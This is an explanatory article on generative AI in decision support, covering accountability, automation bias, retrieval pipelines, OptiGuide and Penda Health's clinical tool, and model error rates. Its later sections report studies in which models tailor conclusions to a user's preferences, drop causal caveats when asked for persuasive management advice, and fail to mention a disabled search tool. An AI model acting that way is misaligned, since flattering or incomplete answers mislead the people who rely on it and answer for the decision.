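# Generative AI in decision support systems and the human who answers for the decision

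## What decision support is and what it means to be accountable for a decision

A decision support system is software that gives information or advice to the person making a decision, such as a manager setting a budget, a doctor choosing a drug or a lender reviewing an account. Many of these systems now contain a generative model, which produces new text, code or images. In decision support, this is usually a large language model, which produces text. The usual argument for leaving the decision to the person is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision", a line attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual.

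The origin of the line is poorly documented. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", with no further source. The software developer Simon Willison tried to trace it and believes that the image of the page first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet (*A computer can never be held accountable*, 2025). Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing, but this is weak evidence against the page because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. The page may well be genuine, but its date and purpose rest on one person's account, so it is safer to treat the line as a saying than as IBM policy.

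The argument depends on an unstated premise, that somebody must be answerable for every management decision. It rules out computers making decisions, but not giving advice. In decision support, software advises, and a person decides and answers for the result. How well this works depends on how much deciding the person still does once the software has summarised the evidence, ranked the options and drafted the recommendation.

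### From management reports to language models

In the early 1960s companies began to use computers for billing, payroll and order processing, and then tried to turn the records into reports for managers. Few of these "management information systems" succeeded. *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research* (Arnott and Pervan, 2005) describes reports that were several dozen pages thick but held little a manager could use. Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tried something more interactive. According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, in 1966 Scott Morton had marketing and production managers use a light pen, a 21-inch screen and a computer model to plan the production of laundry equipment.

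The theory followed a few years later in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971). Its division of every decision into three phases comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems in organisations. The phases are intelligence (noticing that something needs deciding), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (picking one). A phase is structured if someone can write down a procedure for it. When all three are structured, a computer can make the whole decision. The paper's example is restocking a part with steady demand and known costs: when stock falls below a set level, the computer calculates the quantity with a formula and places the order. When one or two phases lack structure, the decision is semi-structured, and Gorry and Scott Morton expected interactive systems to be most useful for these decisions. When no phase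 is structured, they thought a system could only provide data and good ways of displaying it.

Gorry and Scott Morton also expected the boundary to move. Restocking had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did it better than most people, at least on average and for standard items. They did not think this threatened managers, because for every problem solved there were ten more. But companies had already handed a manager's decision to a formula eight years before the IBM line's supposed date, so the line never described practice.

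Their working paper still used the term "Management Decision Systems". Power finds the first use of "decision support system" in the version they published in a journal the same year. Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, credits the term to Peter Keen in the late 1970s, which looks too late. By 1978, Keen and Scott Morton had defined such systems as aids for decisions in which "the manager's judgment is essential".

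According to Arnott and Pervan, artificial intelligence research had long aimed to replace human decision makers, whereas decision support aimed to help them. The expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, could serve either purpose. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics and which a Stanford group began in the spring of 1972 (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984, *Preface*). One rule in a teaching version of the program is roughly this: if the culture comes from blood, the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

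MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program. The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the prescribers. The test was fair, though ten cases is a small sample.

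Yet no hospital ever used MYCIN in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the same book, explains why. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, much of it spent typing in laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. Most physicians were already satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. MYCIN's builders had also deliberately avoided the problem of understanding free English, so doctors gave one- or two-word answers to the program's questions and could not enter a crucial fact until the relevant question came up.

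Most of the rules that did reach daily medical use were more modest. Prescribing software checks a new order for dangerous drug combinations and shows a warning. In one hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such warnings, of which prescribers overrode 92%. Many warnings don't matter for the patient in question, so this rate is less alarming than it sounds. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 primary-care providers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of harms such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Researchers call the underlying process alert fatigue, which *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes as a physician's declining response to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly.

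Predictive scores attach a number to a case and leave the reader to act on it. *Interval Coded Scoring* describes the simplest kind, in which each rule, such as whether the patient is older than a threshold, carries points, and the total corresponds to a risk observed in practice. Doctors can add up a score such as CURB-65, for pneumonia, by hand. Lenders use statistical models to produce similar scores from payment histories.

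*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes a tool that American Express put into use across the United States in December 1991. The tool combined scores and rules, and it is a useful reference point because it supported an ordinary decision about what to do with a risky account. Statistical models picked out the risky accounts and put them in a queue for analysts. Resolving one had previously taken an analyst about 22 separate computer transactions. The Credit Assistant gathered the data in one transaction, pointed out what was unusual and recommended an action, from "look again in a few weeks" to cancelling the card. It also kept analysts within the law, since a collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

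A large language model removes the restriction that MYCIN's builders had to design around. An analyst can paste in a customer's letters, a contract and last year's accounts, ask in her own words whether to extend credit, and get back several paragraphs of argument and a recommendation, without anyone having foreseen her question. In the terms Gorry and Scott Morton used in 1971, the model can contribute to all three phases of an unstructured decision, one with no written procedure for any phase. Their examples included mergers and new products. They insisted that designers work out how a decision is made before building a system to support it. An organisation that buys access to a general-purpose language model can skip that step, which is much of the model's appeal.

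Someone at American Express could read the Credit Assistant's rules and work out what it would recommend for a given account. An organisation using a language model has to test the model on many accounts and generalise from the results, and it can learn little from them about questions it never thought to try.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose the Credit Assistant recommends cancelling a card and the analyst agrees, but it turns out that the customer paid on time and a clerk posted the payment to the wrong account. Who answers for the mistake depends on which of three senses of "answer for" we mean.

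Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and to bear the consequences. The analyst owes her supervisor an explanation and may lose a bonus if the decision was wrong. The company owes the customer an explanation too, and may lose the customer's business. Both are accountable even if neither caused the error.

Causal responsibility belongs to everyone and everything that contributed to the outcome. Several people helped to cancel the card: the clerk, whoever chose the threshold at which the statistical model flags an account, whoever wrote the rule, and the analyst who could have checked the payment record. The software contributed too. Most of these people will never hear about the cancellation. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues that algorithmic advice looks mechanical but depends on a series of human choices about which decisions to support, which data to use and what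 to do with the output.

Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages or a fine. It depends on the law and the contract, so a company can be liable even if none of its staff were careless, and nobody may be liable if the card agreement lets the company cancel whenever it likes.

Software can be a cause, so the IBM line is about the other two. It is easiest to defend when accountability means facing consequences. In 1979 MYCIN could already justify a recommendation when a physician asked, and a language model can write a fluent account of why it recommended cancelling the card, but neither program has a job, money or reputation to lose if the explanation is wrong. If people are to bear the consequences, an organisation still has to decide which people. The consultant Guy Pearce, whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".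 The organisation therefore has to name one person, and give that person enough time and information to reason through the explanation themselves.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which helps to specify what the person is accountable for. At American Express, the statistical model predicted trouble, the rules recommended cancellation, the analyst decided, and the decision was executed when the card stopped working. A tool that drafts the cancellation letter along with its advice combines recommendation, decision and execution in a single click.

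### In, on and over the loop

People who design or regulate these systems describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which software takes in data, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so no card is cancelled until the analyst agrees. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it, as when a supervisor follows a live list of cancellations. A human over the loop sets the goals and limits, for instance that the tool may cancel only accounts more than 90 days overdue, and reviews results in bulk without seeing most individual cases. Writers use these terms loosely, and some treat "on" and "over" as the same thing.

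An organisation can move from one arrangement to another with little formality. The Credit Assistant had a control panel that let managers give the system more authority to resolve certain cases without an analyst when volumes were unexpectedly high. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list this among the system's strengths. Changing the setting changed who decided those cases, even though the software stayed the same.

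The pressure behind that setting comes mostly from the difference in speed between algorithms and people. Meyer notes that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. At five minutes each, reviewing a thousand applications an hour would take more than eighty people. A lender that wants a human in the loop at that volume must pay for those reviewers, accept delays, or cut each review to a few seconds. Cutting review time is the cheapest option, and it still formally counts as having a human in the loop.

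### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well when a tool flags nothing, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1990s, and they distinguish two errors. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the tool recommends cancelling a customer's card, and the analyst cancels it even though the payment record on the next screen shows that the customer has paid. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, the analyst misses a fraudster's account because it never entered the queue, or entered it with nothing marked as unusual.

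At least some of the doctors who overrode nine warnings in ten had the opposite problem. The same person can have both problems. Someone who has learned to click past a tool's warnings may still assume all is well when no warning appears.

Errors of commission are easier to measure than errors of omission because the recommendation is on record and can be compared with the truth. The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, measures errors of commission directly. Errors of omission leave no such record, and they can easily occur in summaries. The Credit Assistant already chose which facts about an account to show the analyst, but it followed rules that a colleague could read and correct. When a language model condenses a customer's file into a paragraph, nobody has written down what it should leave out, and an analyst who reads only the paragraph cannot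 tell that it omits a payment.

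## How a generative model is built into a decision tool

In a decision tool, the language model is one part of a longer pipeline. Other software collects the records, selects passages from them, adds instructions, sends everything to the model and displays the result. A fact can therefore be lost from the tool's advice well before the model generates any text. The people who configured these steps, often months before the decision, are rarely the ones who will answer for it.

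Take an invented case. A company that makes water pumps needs 20,000 rubber seals over the next year, in twelve monthly deliveries, and five suppliers have quoted. A buyer who read everything would find this:

| Supplier | Quoted price per seal | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ardent | €4.10 | Late with four of last year's twelve deliveries, each costing about €2,000 in overtime |
| Birch | €4.60 | A contract appendix cuts the price to €3.90 above 15,000 seals a year |
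| Calder | €4.30 | Always on time |
| Dunmore | €4.00 | The company has never bought from it |
| Esk | €4.45 | Renewed its quality certificate last week |

On these facts, Birch is cheapest, at €78,000 for the year. Dunmore would cost €80,000, with some risk because it is new. Ardent's seals cost €82,000, or about €90,000 if Ardent is late as often as it was last year.

### From the records to the screen

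The tool first reads records from the purchasing database, but Dunmore sent its quote as a photo in an email to the buyer's colleague, so the tool compares only four suppliers. A buyer working by hand might miss the email too, but she would know which folders she had opened. With the tool, whoever connected the data sources decided where to look.

The next step is retrieval. The company has thousands of pages of contracts, and sending them all with every question would be slow and expensive. The usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation, cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity score ranks the passages by how close they are to the question, and the model receives only the top ones, up to a limit set by the designer. If the limit is ten, the model won't receive Birch's discount, which is in an appendix on annual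 rebates that doesn't mention seals and ranks fourteenth. The model therefore receives a price of €4.60 without the discount.

The same technology can also find what people miss. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a car maker that ran thousands of supplier contracts through a language model. The model found discounts for large orders that the purchasing staff had never claimed, and the company saved millions of dollars. Whether a tool finds Birch's discount depends mostly on whether the model is given the appendix.

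The prompt is the text sent with the question that sets out the task and the organisation's policy. Here the purchasing department has written that the model should recommend the cheapest supplier with a valid quality certificate. The database still holds the old expiry date for Esk, so the model excludes it. The buyer might have phoned Esk, or accepted a certificate that was a week late, but the prompt already fixes which criteria count and how strictly. Adding every exception to the prompt can make the model's answers worse. When Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, built an advice tool for its clinicians, its developers found that very extensive prompts made the answers narrower and less accurate, according to Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*.

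The model then writes about the three remaining suppliers. It could make something up, and it also has to select what to emphasise. It condenses four late deliveries out of twelve into "some delays", which is true, but the buyer cannot work out the €8,000 of overtime from that phrase.

To calculate the totals, the model calls a calculator. It writes a short command, and other software runs it and returns the answer as text. The model can call a database or an optimiser in the same way. The calculator multiplies price by quantity and returns €82,000 for Ardent, €86,000 for Calder and €92,000 for Birch. The arithmetic is correct, but the model chose a formula that leaves out overtime.

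The interface puts Ardent at the top beside an "Approve" button, with Calder below it and Birch behind a link marked "Show more". The designer chose the order and the default. Some systems also vary the display by reader. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a planning tool that turns an optimiser's results into summaries and performance indicators tailored to each person's role. This spares people figures they don't need, but two colleagues discussing the same plan may be looking at different evidence.

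Last, the tool keeps a log. If the log stores only the recommendation and the time of approval, it will show that the buyer picked the cheapest of three suppliers, when in fact she paid about €12,000 more than she needed to. To find out why, someone would need the retrieved passages, the calculator's inputs and the versions of the prompt and model used that day. Even those would not include Dunmore's quote, which never entered the system. The choice of what to log determines how much of the decision the buyer can later explain, but it is easy to leave to the software's default settings.

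### What job the model does

The supplier tool uses the model as a recommender, but the same model could do other jobs. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models that support human decisions and sorted the models' uses into 17 roles, which they place on a scale from human to AI control. Forty-two per cent of the papers combined at least two roles. A model asked to act as an expert or a judge usually produces a final answer that a person can simply accept, while a model asked to prepare data leaves more of the decision with the person. They add that cleaning and structuring data also involves value judgements, so the scale is a better guide to who picks the answer than to who influenced it.

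A summariser would give the buyer a page on each supplier and leave the comparison to her. Microsoft uses such a tool to explain changes in its forecasts of demand for servers. The tool compares successive versions of the demand plan and emails a report of who changed what and why, with possible errors marked. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, report that this used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. A summariser can affect the buyer's decision even though it recommends nothing, because the pages she reads are already missing Dunmore, Esk's new certificate and Birch's discount.

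A recommender also picks one of the options. The buyer can still ask for the others, but she now needs a reason to.

A critic comments only after the person has done some of the work, and only when it detects a possible problem. The buyer might choose Ardent herself and then get a warning about late deliveries. This lets her choose first, and it saves time because most decisions need no comment. However, the system now determines which problems warrant an interruption. If its instructions cover delivery risk but not missed discounts, she will hear nothing about Birch and may take the silence as approval.

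With a plain-language front end, the model translates the buyer's questions into problems for an optimiser to solve. The quality of the answers depends on the translation, because the optimiser will solve whatever problem it receives.

An agent runs the whole analysis, choosing which records to open, what to calculate and when to stop. The supplier tool's designer fixed the number of passages at ten, but an agent can follow a contract's reference to an appendix and read that too. With access to email, it might find Dunmore's quote. It might also stop after three good quotes, and it might take a different route if given the same request on another day. Chappidi and colleagues left out agents meant to bypass human review, so none of their roles quite matches this one. The main difference for the buyer is that nobody can list in advance what the agent will look at, so she has to rely on its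 log.

Chappidi and colleagues also tested whether the role assigned to a model changes its answer. They took 100 radiology reports on patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, half of whom had one, and excluded reports containing the letters "embol" so that the wording would not reveal the answer. They gave the same reports to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, under several roles. Accuracy was lowest (87%) when the model judged another AI's finding of no clot and highest (95%) when it judged another AI's finding of a clot. The gap is only eight reports, and they tried one wording per role, so the ranking of roles deserves little weight.

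The model was also asked for a second opinion on a doctor's finding. In six of the 100 reports, it agreed with the doctor both when the prompt gave the finding as positive and when the prompt gave it as negative. This was a medical test of a single model, but the same worry applies to purchasing, where a critic may be more likely to approve of Ardent if its prompt says the buyer prefers Ardent.

### OptiGuide, a front end to an optimiser

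An optimisation solver searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of mathematical constraints. Microsoft uses one to assign servers to its data centres, and planners check the results. They know the business but often cannot tell why the solver chose a particular supplier or date. Answering one what-if question used to take more than three people to coordinate the investigation, plus an engineer to inspect the plan. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, which Microsoft built so that planners could ask such questions themselves.

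The worked example for OptiGuide is a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. Let x(s, r) be the amount that supplier s sends to roastery r. The solver minimises the total cost of beans, roasting and shipping, while keeping each supplier within its capacity (the sum of x(s, r) over all roasteries cannot exceed C(s)) and meeting demand at each shop. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. OptiGuide sends the model this question, along with example questions and the code that answers them. The model returns code for one extra constraint, x(1, 2) = 0. A safeguard component checks the code, the solver runs again, and the model describes the new plan and its cost in English. The company's input data stays in the solver or database, but the results go back to the model.

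This division of labour is sensible because the model never has to find the best plan. It also gives the user an easy way to catch some errors. Adding a constraint can never make the best plan cheaper, so if the reported cost falls after one is added, there is an error.

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five planning problems. They grouped similar questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as passed only if every answer in it was right. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 passed 59% of the sets. It passed 93% with ten examples of the same kind of question and 84% with ten randomly chosen examples of other kinds, so the tool was weaker on questions its designers had not prepared for.

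The safeguard catches code that crashes, but it can miss code that runs but solves the wrong problem. A planner who asks whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier" could mean earlier than today, than the current plan or than the deadline, and the model may use the wrong reading. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because of a mismatch in a text label. If the model misspells a supplier's name, the new constraint may apply to no supplier, and the result would wrongly show that dropping the supplier costs nothing.

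By 2025 the version in use at Microsoft was about 90% accurate and covered only the most common what-if questions, and the interface showed planners which kinds it supported. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that it saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating server assignments. They also found that the models of the time could not reliably write the full mathematical description of a complex industrial problem, and that there were no good tools for checking such a description. Newer models write much better code than GPT-4 did, so the error rate has probably fallen. But planners no longer need to call the engineers, who were the people most likely to notice that the code was wrong.

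*Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations* (2026) describes a later design that limits the model more formally. The model may propose only priorities, constraints, notes on scenarios and changes to parameters. Other software checks that its parameters fall within set limits, and the solver makes all the final decisions. This guarantees the best plan for the problem as stated, but the guarantee is limited because constraints can decide the outcome. In the supplier example, even a perfect optimiser would have removed Esk, because the certificate rule excluded it before anyone compared prices.

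### AI Consult, a critic in daily use

Penda Health built AI Consult, and the tool's history shows how much depends on when the model gives its output. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but train for less time than doctors. The first version, in 2024, was a button in the electronic medical record. The clinician pressed it and picked one of four prompts: a full consultation, a short summary, a management plan or, from September, feedback on the notes. The tool then sent GPT-4 the whole record of the visit without the patient's identity, so it needed no retrieval step. Clinicians chose the short summary in 61% of uses.

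Obong'o and colleagues found that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Use also varied by clinic. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report that in September 2024 clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at one clinic and 40.7% at another. In 62% of the 1,469 cases that their reviewers examined, the clinician changed nothing in the record after reading the advice. In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, clinicians said they used the tool for difficult or unclear cases. This seems reasonable, but it gives clinicians no reason to consult the tool when they are confident but wrong.

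The second version, introduced in January 2025, therefore runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded and co-wrote the study. Whenever the clinician moves out of one of five fields in the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the model everything entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

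Penda first considered calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Early testing also exposed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of half-finished notes, which produced another red alert. The tick was added late, and without it clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming.

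The prompt sets the thresholds between colours through definitions and examples. Missing vital signs always produce a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history also did at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much. The original alerts were not unreasonable, so in editing the prompt Penda was deciding how thorough a consultation has to be. Green doesn't rule out errors. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that ended in green for diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those that ended in red.

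Penda chose GPT-4o largely for speed, since advice that arrives after the decision is useless. When the tool went live, simultaneous requests slowed it badly, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average reply time under three seconds. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that found no significant reduction in treatment failures, reports a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output fairly repeatable, and a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply. The model cost about four US cents per patient, excluding staff and software development.

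Because this version checks every visit, the number of uses is no longer a good measure of uptake. Penda tracks the share of visits in which the last response in any category was red, which it calls the "left in red" rate. For comparison, it also ran the tool for some clinicians without showing them the alerts. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not. The measure is imperfect because the model reads only the record, so a clinician can clear some alerts by typing in a missing detail without treating the patient any differently.

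The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

### How widely organisations use such tools

Insurance has the clearest figures on generative models. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two-thirds already used them, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), puts the figure at 65% and adds that another 23% planned to start within three years. About 64% of the uses were internal, including document analysis, coding and decision support. The 65% figure covers all these uses, so the share of insurers that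 use a generative model to help decide claims must be lower, perhaps much lower.

Figures for lending mostly cover all kinds of AI, not only generative models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, and 58% for fraud detection. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of the uses. The next survey in the series found that the share of firms using AI had reached 86% by October 2026, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

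Many of these organisations did not build the model they depend on. EIOPA (2026) found that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on models trained by others. The latest British survey found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). An insurer or bank in this position can rewrite its prompts and change its data sources, but it has much less control over the model itself.

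Outside finance, the figures are cruder. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) quotes figures from the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, that put the share of firms using AI at 8.7% in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025. These figures count a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements the same as one that uses it to screen job applicants, and they leave out government offices. For procurement there are individual cases, such as the car maker's discounts and a chemical manufacturer that used a language model to redesign its contract templates. None of these sources gives a rate for hiring, procurement or public administration, so the best adoption figures come from finance, which had already used automated scores for decades.

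## Errors in the recommendation and the difficulty of checking its reasons

In the pump company's case, the tool recommended the wrong supplier because the discount, the overtime and Dunmore's quote were lost in the process. The model invented nothing in that case, but models also add errors. Some are false statements, which a careful reader can catch by looking them up. Others are harder to catch because every sentence is true, or because the answer depended on how the buyer phrased her question.

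### Invented facts and references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. An invented web address follows the same pattern as a real one, and the prediction step doesn't check whether the page exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that models invent sources more often on subjects with little training text. It traces the measurement of the problem to Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The invented references often attached real authors' names to made-up titles.

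Web search has reduced the problem but not ended it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with web search invented 4.8% of the links they cited. The rate was 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Google's agent cited about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or roughly 15 per report, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

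Newer models probably do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had complained of errors. When OpenAI gave both models a task that needed a web search but switched off the search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

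An invented detail in a customer's or patient's record is harder to notice than a dead link, because the rest of the record is real. Agweyu and colleagues found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the advice GPT-4o gave in the 1,469 Kenyan cases in 2024. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". It also reported no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration. The same mistake in a business would be to report that a customer has never missed a payment when the file contains no payment history.

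### Omissions and wrong documents

A model that summarises a file chooses what to keep based on patterns in its training and the prompt, and neither may reflect the decision this particular buyer faces. Reliable omission rates are scarce because someone has to read the whole record and judge what the output should have contained. The closest recent figure is again from Kenya, where reviewers found that 37 of the 1,469 responses (2.5%) were potentially harmful because they left out a critical possible diagnosis. On this measure the tool did better than the clinicians, whose own first notes had the same fault in 230 cases, but it had the advantage of reading those notes first. The study tested medical advice on short records, so it is weak evidence of how often a model drops an important clause when it condenses a 200-page contract. I expect that rate to be higher.

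When a recommendation relies on the wrong document, the error is in retrieval. Last year's contract is about as close in meaning to the question as this year's, so a similarity score may rank either one first. An agent that runs its own searches can compare the dates, but only if it opens both contracts.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on financial questions. To decide whether a fund may buy more of a security, for example, an analyst needs the version of the fund's mandate in force on the day of the meeting, the relevant clause in it, and the fund's value from a month-end report. None of these documents refers to the others. Each model answered 41 questions three times with a folder of only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. Accuracy fell from 83–89% to 68–81% with the full folder, and for five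 of the six models each correct answer cost about five to seven times as much. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with the full folder ranged from 38% to 71%, although there were only seven such questions.

True accuracy was somewhat higher than this, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". The test also cannot distinguish errors caused by outdated documents from those caused by documents the agent never opened or misread, so the drop does not measure how often documents were stale. Broken web links are a cruder indication of staleness. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent did not open, and most of those had gone stale.

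### Causal claims and the wording of the question

Suppose a firm's staff write reports 40% faster after it adopts AI, but the firm reorganised its workflow at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures whether AI caused the improvement. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six scenarios of this kind, each with a real correlation but too little evidence for a causal claim. One version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data academically, and the other asked for advice based on the same data to use at a management meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as another change at the same time or the lack of a comparison group.

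Depending on the model, 92–100% of responses were cautious with the academic prompt and 7–18% with the management prompt. The models were able to produce the objection. After a single follow-up message asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", it appeared in 71–100% of the cases where it had been missing. Okumura suspects that training is the cause, because people tend to rate answers higher when they match their expectations. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

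The models' caution depended heavily on the request. Five of the six management prompts assumed the direction of the decision, such as by asking how to explain the case effectively, and they produced one cautious response out of 200. The sixth asked how the company should judge the matter, and three of the four models were cautious every time. That prompt covered only one scenario, so its content may explain some of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the tested models, also did the scoring, although it agreed with Okumura's own blind scores on 90% of a sample of 50. The result is still concerning for management use, because "help me present this" is an ordinary request.

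The general cause is that a model responds to all of its input, including parts that should not affect the answer, such as the user's opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, added signs of a user's preference to questions for 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the preference might appear in a user profile, emails or browsing history. They counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the added preference but took a stance with it. In those cases, the stance matched the preference 43–58% of the time, depending on how the preference appeared. These figures overstate the influence, because the researchers paired each question with opposite preferences in different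 runs, so a model that ignored the preferences would still match them some of the time.

Models differ in how readily they change an answer when a user challenges it. In the tests reported in *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was stable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the later Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

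The order of the options is also part of the input and could affect the recommendation. Gema and colleagues checked for a related effect in a side task, where models read a document and said which of two labelled positions it supported. The labelling made little difference overall, though one small model showed a larger imbalance. Picking the position that a document supports is easier than ranking five suppliers, so this is weak reassurance about rankings. An organisation can easily run its own test by shuffling the suppliers and asking again, and a different winner would mean that the quotes did not decide the recommendation.

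### Stated confidence

Many tools can attach a confidence to each recommendation, which would let a reviewer spend her time on the doubtful ones. This works only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90%. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. To compute it, sort the recommendations into groups by stated confidence. Then

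ECE = Σ (n / N) × |c − a|

where the sum runs over the groups, n is the number of cases in a group, N is the total number of cases, c is the group's average stated confidence and a is the share that were right.

Suppose a tool makes 300 recommendations. It gives 200 of them a confidence of 90%, and 150 of these (75%) are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10.

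An average error of ten points is more serious than it sounds here, because all of it falls on the recommendations that a busy reviewer would approve with little checking. She would expect 20 mistakes among the 200, but there are 50. Another weakness of the measure is that it changes with the number of groups. It also gives a perfect score of zero to a tool that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, although that confidence never helps anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

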